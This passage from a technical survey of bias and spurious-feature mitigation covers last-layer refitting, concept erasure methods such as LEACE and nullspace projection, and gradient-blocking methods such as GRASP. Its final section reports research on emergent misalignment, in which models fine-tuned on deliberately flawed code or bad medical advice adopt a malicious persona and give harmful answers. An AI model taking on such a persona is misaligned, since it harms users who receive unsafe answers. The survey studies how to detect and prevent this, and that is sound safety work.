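In the second row, increasing the weight on the mixture would amplify the noise from the spurious feature along with the useful signal. Ye and colleagues prove that a similar problem remains when the representation has more dimensions but still fewer than the input.

They tested this on Waterbirds by deliberately mislabelling some of the training images while keeping the background wrong as a guide to the label in 5 percent of them. They then refitted the last layer and measured worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled test images:

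| Mislabelled training images | Pretrained features only | Standard training | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Training on the task improved the representation slightly when no labels were wrong, but made it 5.5 points worse than the pretrained one when 10 percent were wrong. Ye and colleagues' method, Freeze then Train, protects some of the pretrained information. Without using labels, it finds the directions in which the pretrained representation varies most and freezes them as a quarter of the features. It then trains the remaining features as usual.

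This failure seems unlikely for negation in MultiNLI, because most hypotheses contain no negation word, so negation predicts the label poorly overall. Izmailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-base on MultiNLI raised its worst-group accuracy with a refitted classification layer from 37.4 to 73.8 percent, so training added useful information. The risk is probably greater for datasets with noisy labels and a spurious feature that almost always predicts the label correctly.

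### Refitting on biased data

Retraining a biased model's last layer on balanced data tests whether the model contains enough useful information to become more robust. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) instead retrained the last layer of a debiased model on the original, biased data to see whether the remaining information about gender could bring the bias back.

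Their first task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa on the original data and on three debiased versions. Subsampling discarded biographies until each profession had as many men as women, while oversampling repeated biographies to reach the same balance. Scrubbing removed first names and words such as "she" and "husband". They then probed each model for gender, froze its encoder and trained a new classification layer on the original data.

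One of their bias measures is the correlation, across professions, between the percentage of women in a profession and the gender gap in the model's accuracy, which is the share of women it classifies correctly minus the share of men. A high value means the model recognises women better in professions where women are common. A second measure adds up the differences between men's and women's false positive rates, which shows the size of the differences as well as their pattern.

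| Training data | Gender compression | Correlation: original layer | Correlation: refitted layer | False positive gap: original layer | False positive gap: refitted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.073 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.068 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Subsampling reduced bias in the predictions the most, but it did not significantly change how extractable gender was. Refitting the classification layer removed 83 percent of the difference in correlation between the subsampled model and the original one and returned the false positive gap to its usual size, which indicates that subsampling had reduced bias mostly through that layer.

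The bias did not return on every measure. Sufficiency compares men and women who receive the same prediction, for example by how often those labelled as teachers really are teachers. Higher scores mean more bias. The subsampled model scored 1.22 before refitting and only 1.32 after it, while the model trained on the original data scored 9.70 after refitting.

Orgad and colleagues also used subsampled data to train a classification layer on top of a RoBERTa encoder that they never fine-tuned. Gender was highly extractable from this encoder, with a compression of 10.12, yet the correlation was 0.15, even lower than with fine-tuning. Because the encoder was fixed, the low bias must have come from the classification layer.

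Low extractability doesn't guarantee low bias either. The scrubbed model had the lowest compression but a correlation of 0.70, almost the same as that of the model trained on the original data. Biographies contain other information associated with gender. The correlation also doesn't depend on how large the gaps are, so small gaps that follow the usual pattern still produce a high value.

Subsampling and oversampling both make gender independent of occupation, but compression was more than twice as high with oversampling. Changing a person's gender does not change their occupation, so gender should be an irrelevant feature in Joshi and colleagues' sense. By their account, it should fade when training data are balanced, but it did not with oversampling. Repeated biographies may be easier to memorise, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

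The second task was coreference resolution, which means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The test sentences link a pronoun to a profession, as in "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy." The researchers measured bias as how much better the model does when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the profession. To debias the training data, they removed named entities, added copies with male entities replaced by female ones, or did both.

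| Training data | Gender compression | Accuracy gap (F1): original layer | Accuracy gap (F1): refitted layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Much less of the bias returned in this task. Refitting restored 36 percent of the bias that training with swapped copies had removed, and 12 percent when the researchers had also removed names. The methods that reduced bias also made gender harder to extract.

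Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression can reveal superficial debiasing. In the occupation task, compression explained 5 percent of the variance in the correlation measure before refitting and 30 percent after it. For the false positive gap, the share fell from 35 to 5 percent, so the relationship depends on the measure. In the coreference task, compression explained 82 percent of the variance in the accuracy gap before refitting and 71 percent after. These calculations use many random seeds but only four versions of the training data per task, so they are weaker evidence about new debiasing methods than the number of runs suggests.

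A debiased model whose representation still contains gender becomes biased again only if someone fits a new layer, as developers often do when they reuse an encoder for another task. The test is easier to interpret for gender than for negation, because a new layer should not use gender to predict an occupation, while "not" may be legitimate evidence for a new NLI layer.

### Debiasing an encoder before fine-tuning

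Developers can also try to remove gender bias from a pretrained encoder before fine-tuning, so that every model built on it benefits. Two later studies suggest that these methods often leave gender encoded.

In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues tested three of these methods on BERT-large and ALBERT-large. The first continues pretraining on text with gendered words swapped. The second trains the encoder to make its vectors for words such as "doctor" perpendicular to those for words such as "she", and the third subtracts a gender direction from the encoder's output. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the vectors of explicitly female words from those of explicitly male words, then applied it to words that are only stereotypically gendered, such as "nurse" and "engineer".

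The debiased encoders still contained significant gender information, and no method on its own consistently reduced bias in the classifiers built on them. Standard bias scores didn't reliably detect this. For BERT-large, making the vectors perpendicular greatly improved one such score and worsened another, while subtracting a gender direction did the opposite.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* measured compression in each layer of several encoders and found that gender was most extractable from the last layer. In BERT-large, compression in that layer was 23.08. Swapping gendered words throughout pretraining lowered it to 11.98, but swapping them after pretraining lowered it only to 20.34. Increasing dropout, a form of regularisation, after pretraining raised compression in BERT-base from 23.47 to 24.63.

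Ordinary fine-tuning had a larger effect than most of these methods. Training the encoders to predict occupations made gender much harder to extract, often harder than from encoders with random weights. Orgad and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. Compression was 10.12 in the pretrained encoder, 4.12 after fine-tuning and 5.61 with random weights. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI has the opposite effect on negation and word overlap, which become easier to extract.

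The 2025 study suggests that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer. Its probes alone can't establish this, because a classification layer can use gender information even when the encoder contains only a little of it. Orgad and colleagues' refitting experiment supports the inference for subsampled data. But it also shows that an encoder with a compression of 3.57 still contains enough gender information for a new layer to restore most of the bias on several measures.

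## Removing the feature from the representation

Concept erasure alters a representation until a probe can no longer detect the spurious feature in it. A classification layer that receives the altered representation should be unable to use the feature either. The hard part is removing the feature without also removing evidence that the task needs.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, use linear probes to find the directions that encode a feature, and delete them one at a time:

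1. Freeze the encoder and train a linear probe, with weight vector w, to predict the feature from the representation z.
2. Replace every z with z − (w · z / ‖w‖²) w. The result is perpendicular to w, so this probe now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered representations and project again. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common value.
4. Refit the classification layer on the altered representations.

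The vectors for which w · z = 0 form the nullspace of w, which gives the method its name. For a two-dimensional example, let the sign of z₁ determine the label and the sign of z₂ show whether the spurious feature is present. A probe with w = (0, 1) detects the feature perfectly, and projection sets z₂ to zero:

| Label | Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | present | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
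| negative | absent | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| negative | present | −1, 3 | −1, 0 |
| positive | absent | 1, −3 | 1, 0 |

The feature is gone after one round, and z₁ still gives the label.

Removing a feature from real representations usually takes many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a set of pretrained word vectors in 35 rounds, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7 percent.

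They also tested how the downside of removing a feature depends on how strongly the feature correlates with the label. The model classified the sentiment of tweets, and the feature to remove was the author's race, inferred from dialect. They varied the shares of positive and negative tweets written in African American English, keeping the sum of the two shares at 100%. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, where a true positive rate is the share of tweets with a given sentiment that the model labels correctly.

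| Share of positive tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The model had probably gained some of the lost accuracy in the lower rows by using race, since accuracy before projection rose with the correlation. But the 67 percent accuracy after projection is well below the 76 percent that the model reached without any correlation, so projection probably removed information about sentiment too.

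### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to keep the feature out of the representation while the encoder is still learning. A second classifier, the adversary A, learns to predict the feature a from the representation R(x). The encoder and the classification layer F minimise

ℓ(F(R(x)), y) − λ ℓ(A(R(x)), a)

while the adversary minimises its own loss, ℓ(A(R(x)), a). The encoder therefore gains by making the adversary fail, and λ sets how much this counts relative to the task.

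Ravfogel and colleagues describe adversarial training as notoriously difficult. They cite 2018 experiments by Elazar and Goldberg, in which the adversary appeared unable to predict the feature, but a new classifier with the same architecture often still could. The encoder is trained only to make one particular adversary fail, so that failure is weak evidence that the feature has been removed. It is better to test for the feature with a new probe trained after the encoder is frozen.

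### Closed-form erasure

Linear erasure doesn't need repeated probes. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that no linear probe can beat a constant prediction if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the feature. One direction follows from the convexity of the probe's training loss. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over examples with a given feature value is at least the loss at their average score. If every feature value has the same average representation, it also has the same average score, so predicting that score for every example does at least as well as the probe.

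Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance. With μ the average representation and Σ its covariance matrix, it computes

r(z) = z − W⁻¹ P W (z − μ), where W = Σ^(−1/2)

Multiplying by W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. P picks out the part that covaries with the feature, W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling, and the method subtracts the result from z. For a yes-or-no feature, this removes a single direction. The theorem also helps explain why, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), projecting out only the difference between the two groups' averages removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection.

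The guarantee is that no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss, such as the usual log loss, than the best constant prediction. It holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser, and it concerns loss rather than accuracy. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that 90 percent of the examples with the feature are positive and 90 percent of those without it are negative. LEACE then leaves one dimension, along which the examples differ by 3z₁ − 2z₂:

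| Label | Feature | Share of examples with this feature value | 3z₁ − 2z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | present | 90% | 1 |
| negative | present | 10% | −9 |
| negative | absent | 90% | −1 |
| positive | absent | 10% | 9 |

This number averages zero whether the feature is present or absent, so a probe trained with log loss gives it no weight. Yet guessing "present" whenever the number is positive would be right 90 percent of the time.

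The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to the examples of each label taken separately. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies described earlier. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the average gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, although gender was still linearly undetectable in the dataset as a whole.

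A nonlinear probe may recover more of the feature than a linear one. For example, if a feature is present whenever two coordinates have the same sign, representations with and without it can have identical averages, but a small neural network can easily tell them apart. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. The remaining information matters little if a linear classification layer directly follows the eraser, but it matters more if the erased representation passes through further layers of the model or another developer builds a nonlinear classifier on it.

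*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes for traits such as gender and ethnicity across many language models. Linear probes did about as well overall, though nonlinear probes did better on one large dataset of online comments and with some models. The study probed intact representations, so the result suggests that most of the readily available information is linear, but it doesn't show what remains after linear erasure.

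*Shielded Representations* (Iskander et al., 2023) replaces the linear probe with a neural network and uses its gradients to move each representation to the network's decision boundary. This extends erasure to that kind of network but doesn't guarantee that other kinds can't recover the feature. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is computationally infeasible in general to protect a representation against every nonlinear probe without destroying it.

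### Erasing overlap and punctuation

Joshi and colleagues used nullspace projection to test their distinction between necessary and irrelevant features. If a model needs word overlap in combination with other evidence, removing overlap should hurt its performance on the task, while removing an irrelevant feature such as "!!" should not.

The experiments used RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on subsampled MultiNLI data in which the feature and the label were independent. After each round of projection, two linear classifiers were fitted to the altered representation, one to detect the feature and one to predict the NLI label. The analysis focused on the minority examples, such as non-entailed pairs with high word overlap.

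Overlap was hard to remove. Probe accuracy fell substantially only at around 300 rounds, and at the same point accuracy fell sharply on the minority examples and less on average. Joshi and colleagues suggest that, without the information about overlap, the classifier handles the easy majority examples at the expense of the minority ones. When negation was removed, task accuracy stayed much higher for longer but eventually dropped suddenly. Removing punctuation had little effect on task accuracy.

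These results fit the distinction, but the damage may have other causes. Three hundred rounds can delete 300 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, and Joshi and colleagues don't report deleting the same number of random dimensions for comparison. They balanced the probes' data so that each value of the feature was equally common, but they don't say whether the feature was also independent of the NLI label in those data. If it wasn't, the probes may have relied partly on information about entailment, and projection would have deleted task information unrelated to overlap.

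### Why projection can delete task features

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even under conditions that favour the probe. They assume that:

- the encoder is frozen, and its representation consists of separate task coordinates and feature coordinates;
- the feature coordinates alone are enough for a linear probe to detect the feature perfectly;
- among the examples closest to that ideal probe's boundary, the task coordinates also separate the two values of the feature;
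- the probe is a max-margin classifier, the endpoint of long training without regularisation.

According to the theorem, the trained probe nevertheless puts some weight on the task coordinates, because doing so increases the distance between the boundary and the closest examples.

The two-dimensional example meets these conditions. A probe with w = (0, 1) has a margin of 1, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each lie one unit from its boundary. A probe with w = (1, 1) is also right on every example, and its margin is √2, or about 1.41. This is the largest margin possible, so training ends at (1, 1), and projection deletes that direction:

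| Label | Feature | Before | After removing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | present | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| negative | absent | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| negative | present | −1, 3 | −2, 2 |
| positive | absent | 1, −3 | 2, −2 |

The two examples that fit the correlation now have identical representations, so no classifier can tell their labels apart. A classifier can still detect the feature from the exceptions, so the next round deletes the remaining direction and leaves nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that the damage from the first round is irreversible in general and that enough rounds can shrink the representation to zero.

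They tested these predictions without the theorem's restrictions, using RoBERTa on three real datasets. In MultiNLI, the task was to separate contradictions from other sentence pairs, and the spurious feature was negation. The other two datasets consisted of tweets. In one, the task was to classify sentiment, and the feature was the author's race. In the other, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the feature was the author's gender.

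For each dataset, they first trained a classifier only on examples with one value of the feature, so that it had no reason to use the feature. A good erasure method should not reduce such a classifier's accuracy. They then ran up to 20 rounds of projection, varying κ, the share of examples in which the feature and the label agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) to 0.99. Accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI at every κ above 0.5, and it fell below 60 percent on both sets of tweets. The classification layer stayed frozen in these runs, so the figures may overstate how much information projection destroyed. Refitting the layer could recover information that had only moved to a different direction.

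Stopping early is not safe, because a partly erased model can rely more on the spurious feature than the original did. Kumar and colleagues found this on a synthetic task, where they could edit the feature in the text and measure how far the model's predicted probability moved. With κ = 0.8, when task accuracy began to fall, the edit moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before projection.

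Kumar and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can favour a representation that keeps the spurious feature. The adversary may be no more accurate on this representation than on a clean one, while the task classifier gets a larger margin. The proof also assumes, among other things, that a linear layer follows the frozen encoder and that the feature agrees with the label on the task's hardest examples.

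In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but left a substantial amount, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. It also caused a classifier that had not used negation to start using it. The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at about κ, not at 50 percent. An adversary could reach the same accuracy from a representation that contains only the label, because the label predicts the feature that well. An adversary's accuracy therefore can't show whether the encoder has removed the feature.

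### Erasers that spare the task

The failures are worst when the eraser's training data contain the correlation, so the obvious remedy is to fit the eraser on balanced data. Kumar and colleagues' results partly support this. At κ = 0.5, accuracy did not collapse on MultiNLI, but it still collapsed on their synthetic task, though more slowly.

Balancing helps some erasers more than others. If the four kinds of example in the two-dimensional case are equally common, the averages for the two feature values are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so LEACE removes only z₂. A max-margin probe still ends at (1, 1), because its margin depends on the closest examples, not on how common each kind is.

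Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a remedy that works for both. In some experiments, they trained each round's probe only on examples with a single, randomly chosen label. The positive examples in the two-dimensional case are (1, 1) and (1, −3), which differ only in z₂, so z₁ can't help the probe tell them apart. But their losses on sentiment came from experiments that used this remedy, so it doesn't eliminate such losses in practice.

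In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used group-balanced data to learn a linear map that splits a representation into parts for the label, the spurious feature and everything else. On Waterbirds, training a classifier on the label part alone raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2 to 78.7 percent. Keeping only that part's 20 main directions raised it to 81.7 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for a classifier trained on unbiased data. As with last-layer retraining, this may work less well on text, where useful and spurious features are harder to separate.

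*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces an eraser called SPLICE. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance between the representation and the spurious feature zero, but it also leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. Holstege et al. prove that this second condition often makes no difference, because two projections that delete the same directions give identical predictions if the developer refits a linear layer without regularisation. SPLICE can help only when the last layer stays fixed or when regularisation affects the refit.

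One test kept the last layer of Llama models fixed and used prompts about people in various professions. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in how stereotypically male a profession is multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. LEACE lowered this multiplier to 0.88 and SPLICE lowered it to 0.82. A one-unit rise in how male the word is by definition, as with "waiter" and "waitress", multiplied the odds by 19.0 before erasure, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised this second multiplier from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving a covariance, as SPLICE does, doesn't necessarily preserve behaviour.

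He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, argue that these methods aim at the wrong target. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average representations for two labels, and suppose that within each label the average doesn't depend on the feature. The averages for the two values of the feature then differ by

[P(y = 1 | a = 1) − P(y = 1 | a = 0)] (μ₁ − μ₀)

This is zero only if the feature and the label are uncorrelated or the two labels have the same average. For negation and contradiction in MultiNLI, the difference in brackets is 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46. An eraser fitted to those data can therefore hide negation from linear probes both overall and within each label only if it also removes the linear signal for contradiction.

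In the LEACE example above, the eraser hides the feature overall but not within each label, where 3z₁ − 2z₂ is 8 points lower when the feature is present. The feature is therefore still easy to detect once the label is known. He and colleagues' alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the covariance within each label, which takes at most two directions. In the example, it would delete z₂ and keep z₁. A probe could still guess the feature from the label, but it could do the same with a classifier that ignored everything except the label.

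He et al. tested TC-LEACE on images. On chest X-rays, the goal was to predict a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost under LEACE, with similar leakage about the tube within each diagnosis. Nobody appears to have tried it on negation or overlap. Removing a feature within each label seems to be the right aim when the feature is spurious and irrelevant to the label, but even perfect erasure may do harm when the feature is necessary for the task.

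### Erasure as a test of use

Erasure can also measure how much a model relies on a feature. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. They remove a property from a model's representation and check whether the model's output changes. If it does, they infer that the model was using the property.

The measured effect of removing a feature depends on the method used to remove it. Belrose and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, removing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measuring how well the model predicted masked words. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions and hurt predictions most at layer 6. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions, had mild effects before layer 8, and hurt predictions most at layer 11. The layer 6 result may therefore be due more to the number of dimensions deleted than to the model's use of parts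 of speech.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24. The random control shows that losing dimensions doesn't by itself explain the increase. But the increase also depends on the erasure method, so its size doesn't measure only how much the model uses part-of-speech information.

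Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers didn't use the spurious feature, but their accuracy still fell after projection, so someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that they did use it. A random control doesn't catch this error, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with the task features, whereas the direction found by a probe for a correlated feature can align closely with them. A drop in accuracy is better evidence of use if the eraser was fitted on data where the feature and the label are independent.

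### Removing interpretable features

Another approach lets a person choose what to remove. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active on any input. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as female names or medical terms. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use them in a method called SHIFT:

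1. Find the autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, refit the classifier on the original biased data with those features still off.

The test used the biographies dataset, restricted to nurses and professors. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so there were no exceptions that balancing or down-weighting could have used. A linear classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, was 63 percent accurate on a balanced test set. Switching off 55 features raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, and then refitting the classifier raised it to 93 percent, the same accuracy as a classifier trained on balanced data.

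Critics objected in 2025 that the test is too easy. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier, without an autoencoder, on the biased data that remained. On the balanced set, the classifier was 93.7 percent accurate using an early layer of the model and 86.5 percent accurate using the layer used for SHIFT. They also found that switching off just ten features at the word-embedding stage, before the model combines words, gave 85.6 percent accuracy. SHIFT may therefore have done little more than delete gendered words.

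The objection concerns the dataset and doesn't show that SHIFT fails on harder ones. Switching off only the features after the embedding stage still gave 84 percent average accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group was 58.5 percent, compared with 76 percent when all 55 features were switched off. SHIFT can also reveal a correlation that nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the human judgement and adds a dataset of Amazon reviews, which may be a harder test.

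*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more efficient way to find the features and reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's, but it uses the same biographies, so the objection applies there too. Word overlap would be a harder test, because no list of words defines it and a person would have to recognise a feature that compares two sentences.

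## Blocking the correlation in the weight update

A developer can also restrict only what fine-tuning adds to the model's weights, leaving the data and the pretrained representation alone. Two methods from 2026 do this. GRASP blocks one direction of the weight change during training, while post-hoc truncation deletes most of the change's components afterwards. Both reduced models' reliance on spurious features. However, the spurious part appeared in the largest component of the change in the GRASP experiments, but among the smaller ones in the truncation experiments.

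### The weight update and its spectrum

Fine-tuning turns each pretrained weight matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of the matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative, keeps W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product gives the update:

ΔW = (α/r) BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is usually small. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 1,000,000 numbers, while LoRA with r = 16 trains 32,000.

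The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the input points along the unit vector vᵢ, multiplies that by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that much of the unit vector uᵢ to the output. The components are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the list of singular values is called the spectrum. A LoRA update with r = 16 has at most 16 components, while a full update of the same matrix can have 1,000.

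LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. LoRA added large components in directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did rank-2,048 LoRA on a mathematics dataset. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes the finding as widely replicated. Where a spurious feature ends up in the update might therefore depend on how the developer fine-tunes.

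### How GRASP works

GRASP, the method introduced in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, grew out of research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They mostly did not do so when the training prompts presented the same code as teaching material.

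These models generate text, so the spurious feature correlates with the task rather than with a label. Whoever requested the flawed code determined both the task (writing insecure code) and the persona behind it (an author who hides the flaws on purpose). Fine-tuning can't separate the two, so it makes the persona more likely on every prompt.

GRASP trains the model twice:

1. Fine-tune with LoRA in the standard way.
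2. Compute the SVD of each matrix's update and keep only u₁ and v₁, the directions of the largest component. Discard the rest of the update.
3. Start again from the pretrained model and fine-tune on the same data, but replace each matrix's gradient g with g − (u₁ᵀgv₁) u₁v₁ᵀ at every step.

The subtraction is meant to keep u₁ᵀWv₁ at its pretrained value. Suppose that value is 0.3 and standard fine-tuning raises it to 2.3. GRASP would hold it near 0.3, whereas deleting the component would set it to 0. The paper argues for blocking the new correlation rather than removing the factor, because the pretrained model may need the factor for legitimate purposes. For example, a model that could no longer represent a malicious author might be worse at recognising malicious code.

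The constraint is only approximate, because the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients and LoRA changes W indirectly, through B and A. In practice, little of the blocked component remained in the update. In one model, the component's size relative to the whole update fell from 0.718 to 0.015, averaged over 196 matrices.

### Three assumptions about the gradients

Nobody tells GRASP what the spurious feature is. A theorem shows that the largest component recovers it under three assumptions:

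- Every example pushes the persona in the same direction, u_S v_Sᵀ, though with varying strength.
- The task's average push, μ_T, spreads over r_T directions of roughly equal strength, because a complex task has many parts. Insecure code, for example, includes database injection, weak encryption and hard-coded passwords. Individual examples also add independent noise.
- The persona's average push, ᾱ_S, is much larger than the task's, because the pretrained model didn't expect this persona to accompany the task.

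The match between the true directions and the recovered ones then satisfies

|u₁ · u_S| |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ_S √r_T) − (a noise term that shrinks with more data)

where 1 is a perfect match. If the task's push is half as strong as the persona's and spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8, ignoring noise. If the task's push is three times as strong, the bound is −0.2 and guarantees nothing.

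The third assumption, that the spurious part is the largest component of the update, comes close to assuming the conclusion. A developer can't easily check it without already knowing the spurious feature, and the paper suggests inspecting the top singular vectors and using judgment. The second assumption may also fail for a task like NLI, where every example trains the model to choose among the same three labels. The largest component might then encode the task, and GRASP would block that instead of the spurious part.

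### Comparison with concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on activations instead of gradients. The developer uses interpretability tools to find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, every forward pass projects these directions out, so later layers have to learn the task without them. The developer switches the projection off after training, whereas the concept erasure described earlier stays in place.

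The GRASP experiments fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on the insecure code and asked it eight general questions, 100 times each. The table leaves out incoherent answers. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code on 39.9 percent of the held-out coding prompts.

| Method | Epochs | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code (the task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 2 | 4.0% | 93.9% |
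| Concept ablation, principal components | – | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | – | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed the misalignment, but it learned the task more slowly. After two epochs its task score was slightly below that of concept ablation with a sparse autoencoder, and it scored higher than both ablation methods only after the third epoch. The first fine-tuning run adds two more epochs of training.

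The labelled direction came from the difference between the average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Blocking it worked for one epoch, but most of the misalignment returned in the second, apparently because the model learned another way to express the persona.

The other two experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. One trained it on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The other trained it on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70 percent of them right-leaning and the rest politically neutral. The ablation methods in the table below used directions from the same SVD as GRASP. "Adherence" measures how well answers to medical questions match the bad advice in the training data, since giving such advice is the task here. The political score is an average over text on topics unrelated to finance, with right-leaning text scored 1, left-leaning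 text 0 and anything else 0.5.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Adherence (0–5) | Political score | Financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Standard LoRA | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the political drift by 55 percent. The model trained with it gave financial answers with more content than the standard model's but much less than the pretrained model's, so fine-tuning on these posts mostly made the model worse at the task. On medical advice, GRASP wasn't better on every measure, since ablation during training kept adherence highest.

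None of these comparisons blocks a random direction or the second-largest component, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on choosing the largest one. The model can still do the task after the block, but the blocked component may still have contained task information, because the second training run could learn the same skill along other directions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted persona directions from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning. Projecting these directions out of the activations during training on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7 to 0.0 percent, while projecting out random directions gave 27.5 percent. Projecting the persona directions out of the weight gradient had no effect (26.6 against 26.7 percent).

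This may not contradict GRASP, because Nadaf also found that the persona component made up only 0.3 percent of the total weight change in a related model, so blocking it should barely constrain training. GRASP takes its direction from the update itself and blocks the largest component. It also tested a labelled direction that, like Nadaf's, came from activations, but blocking that direction worked only briefly.

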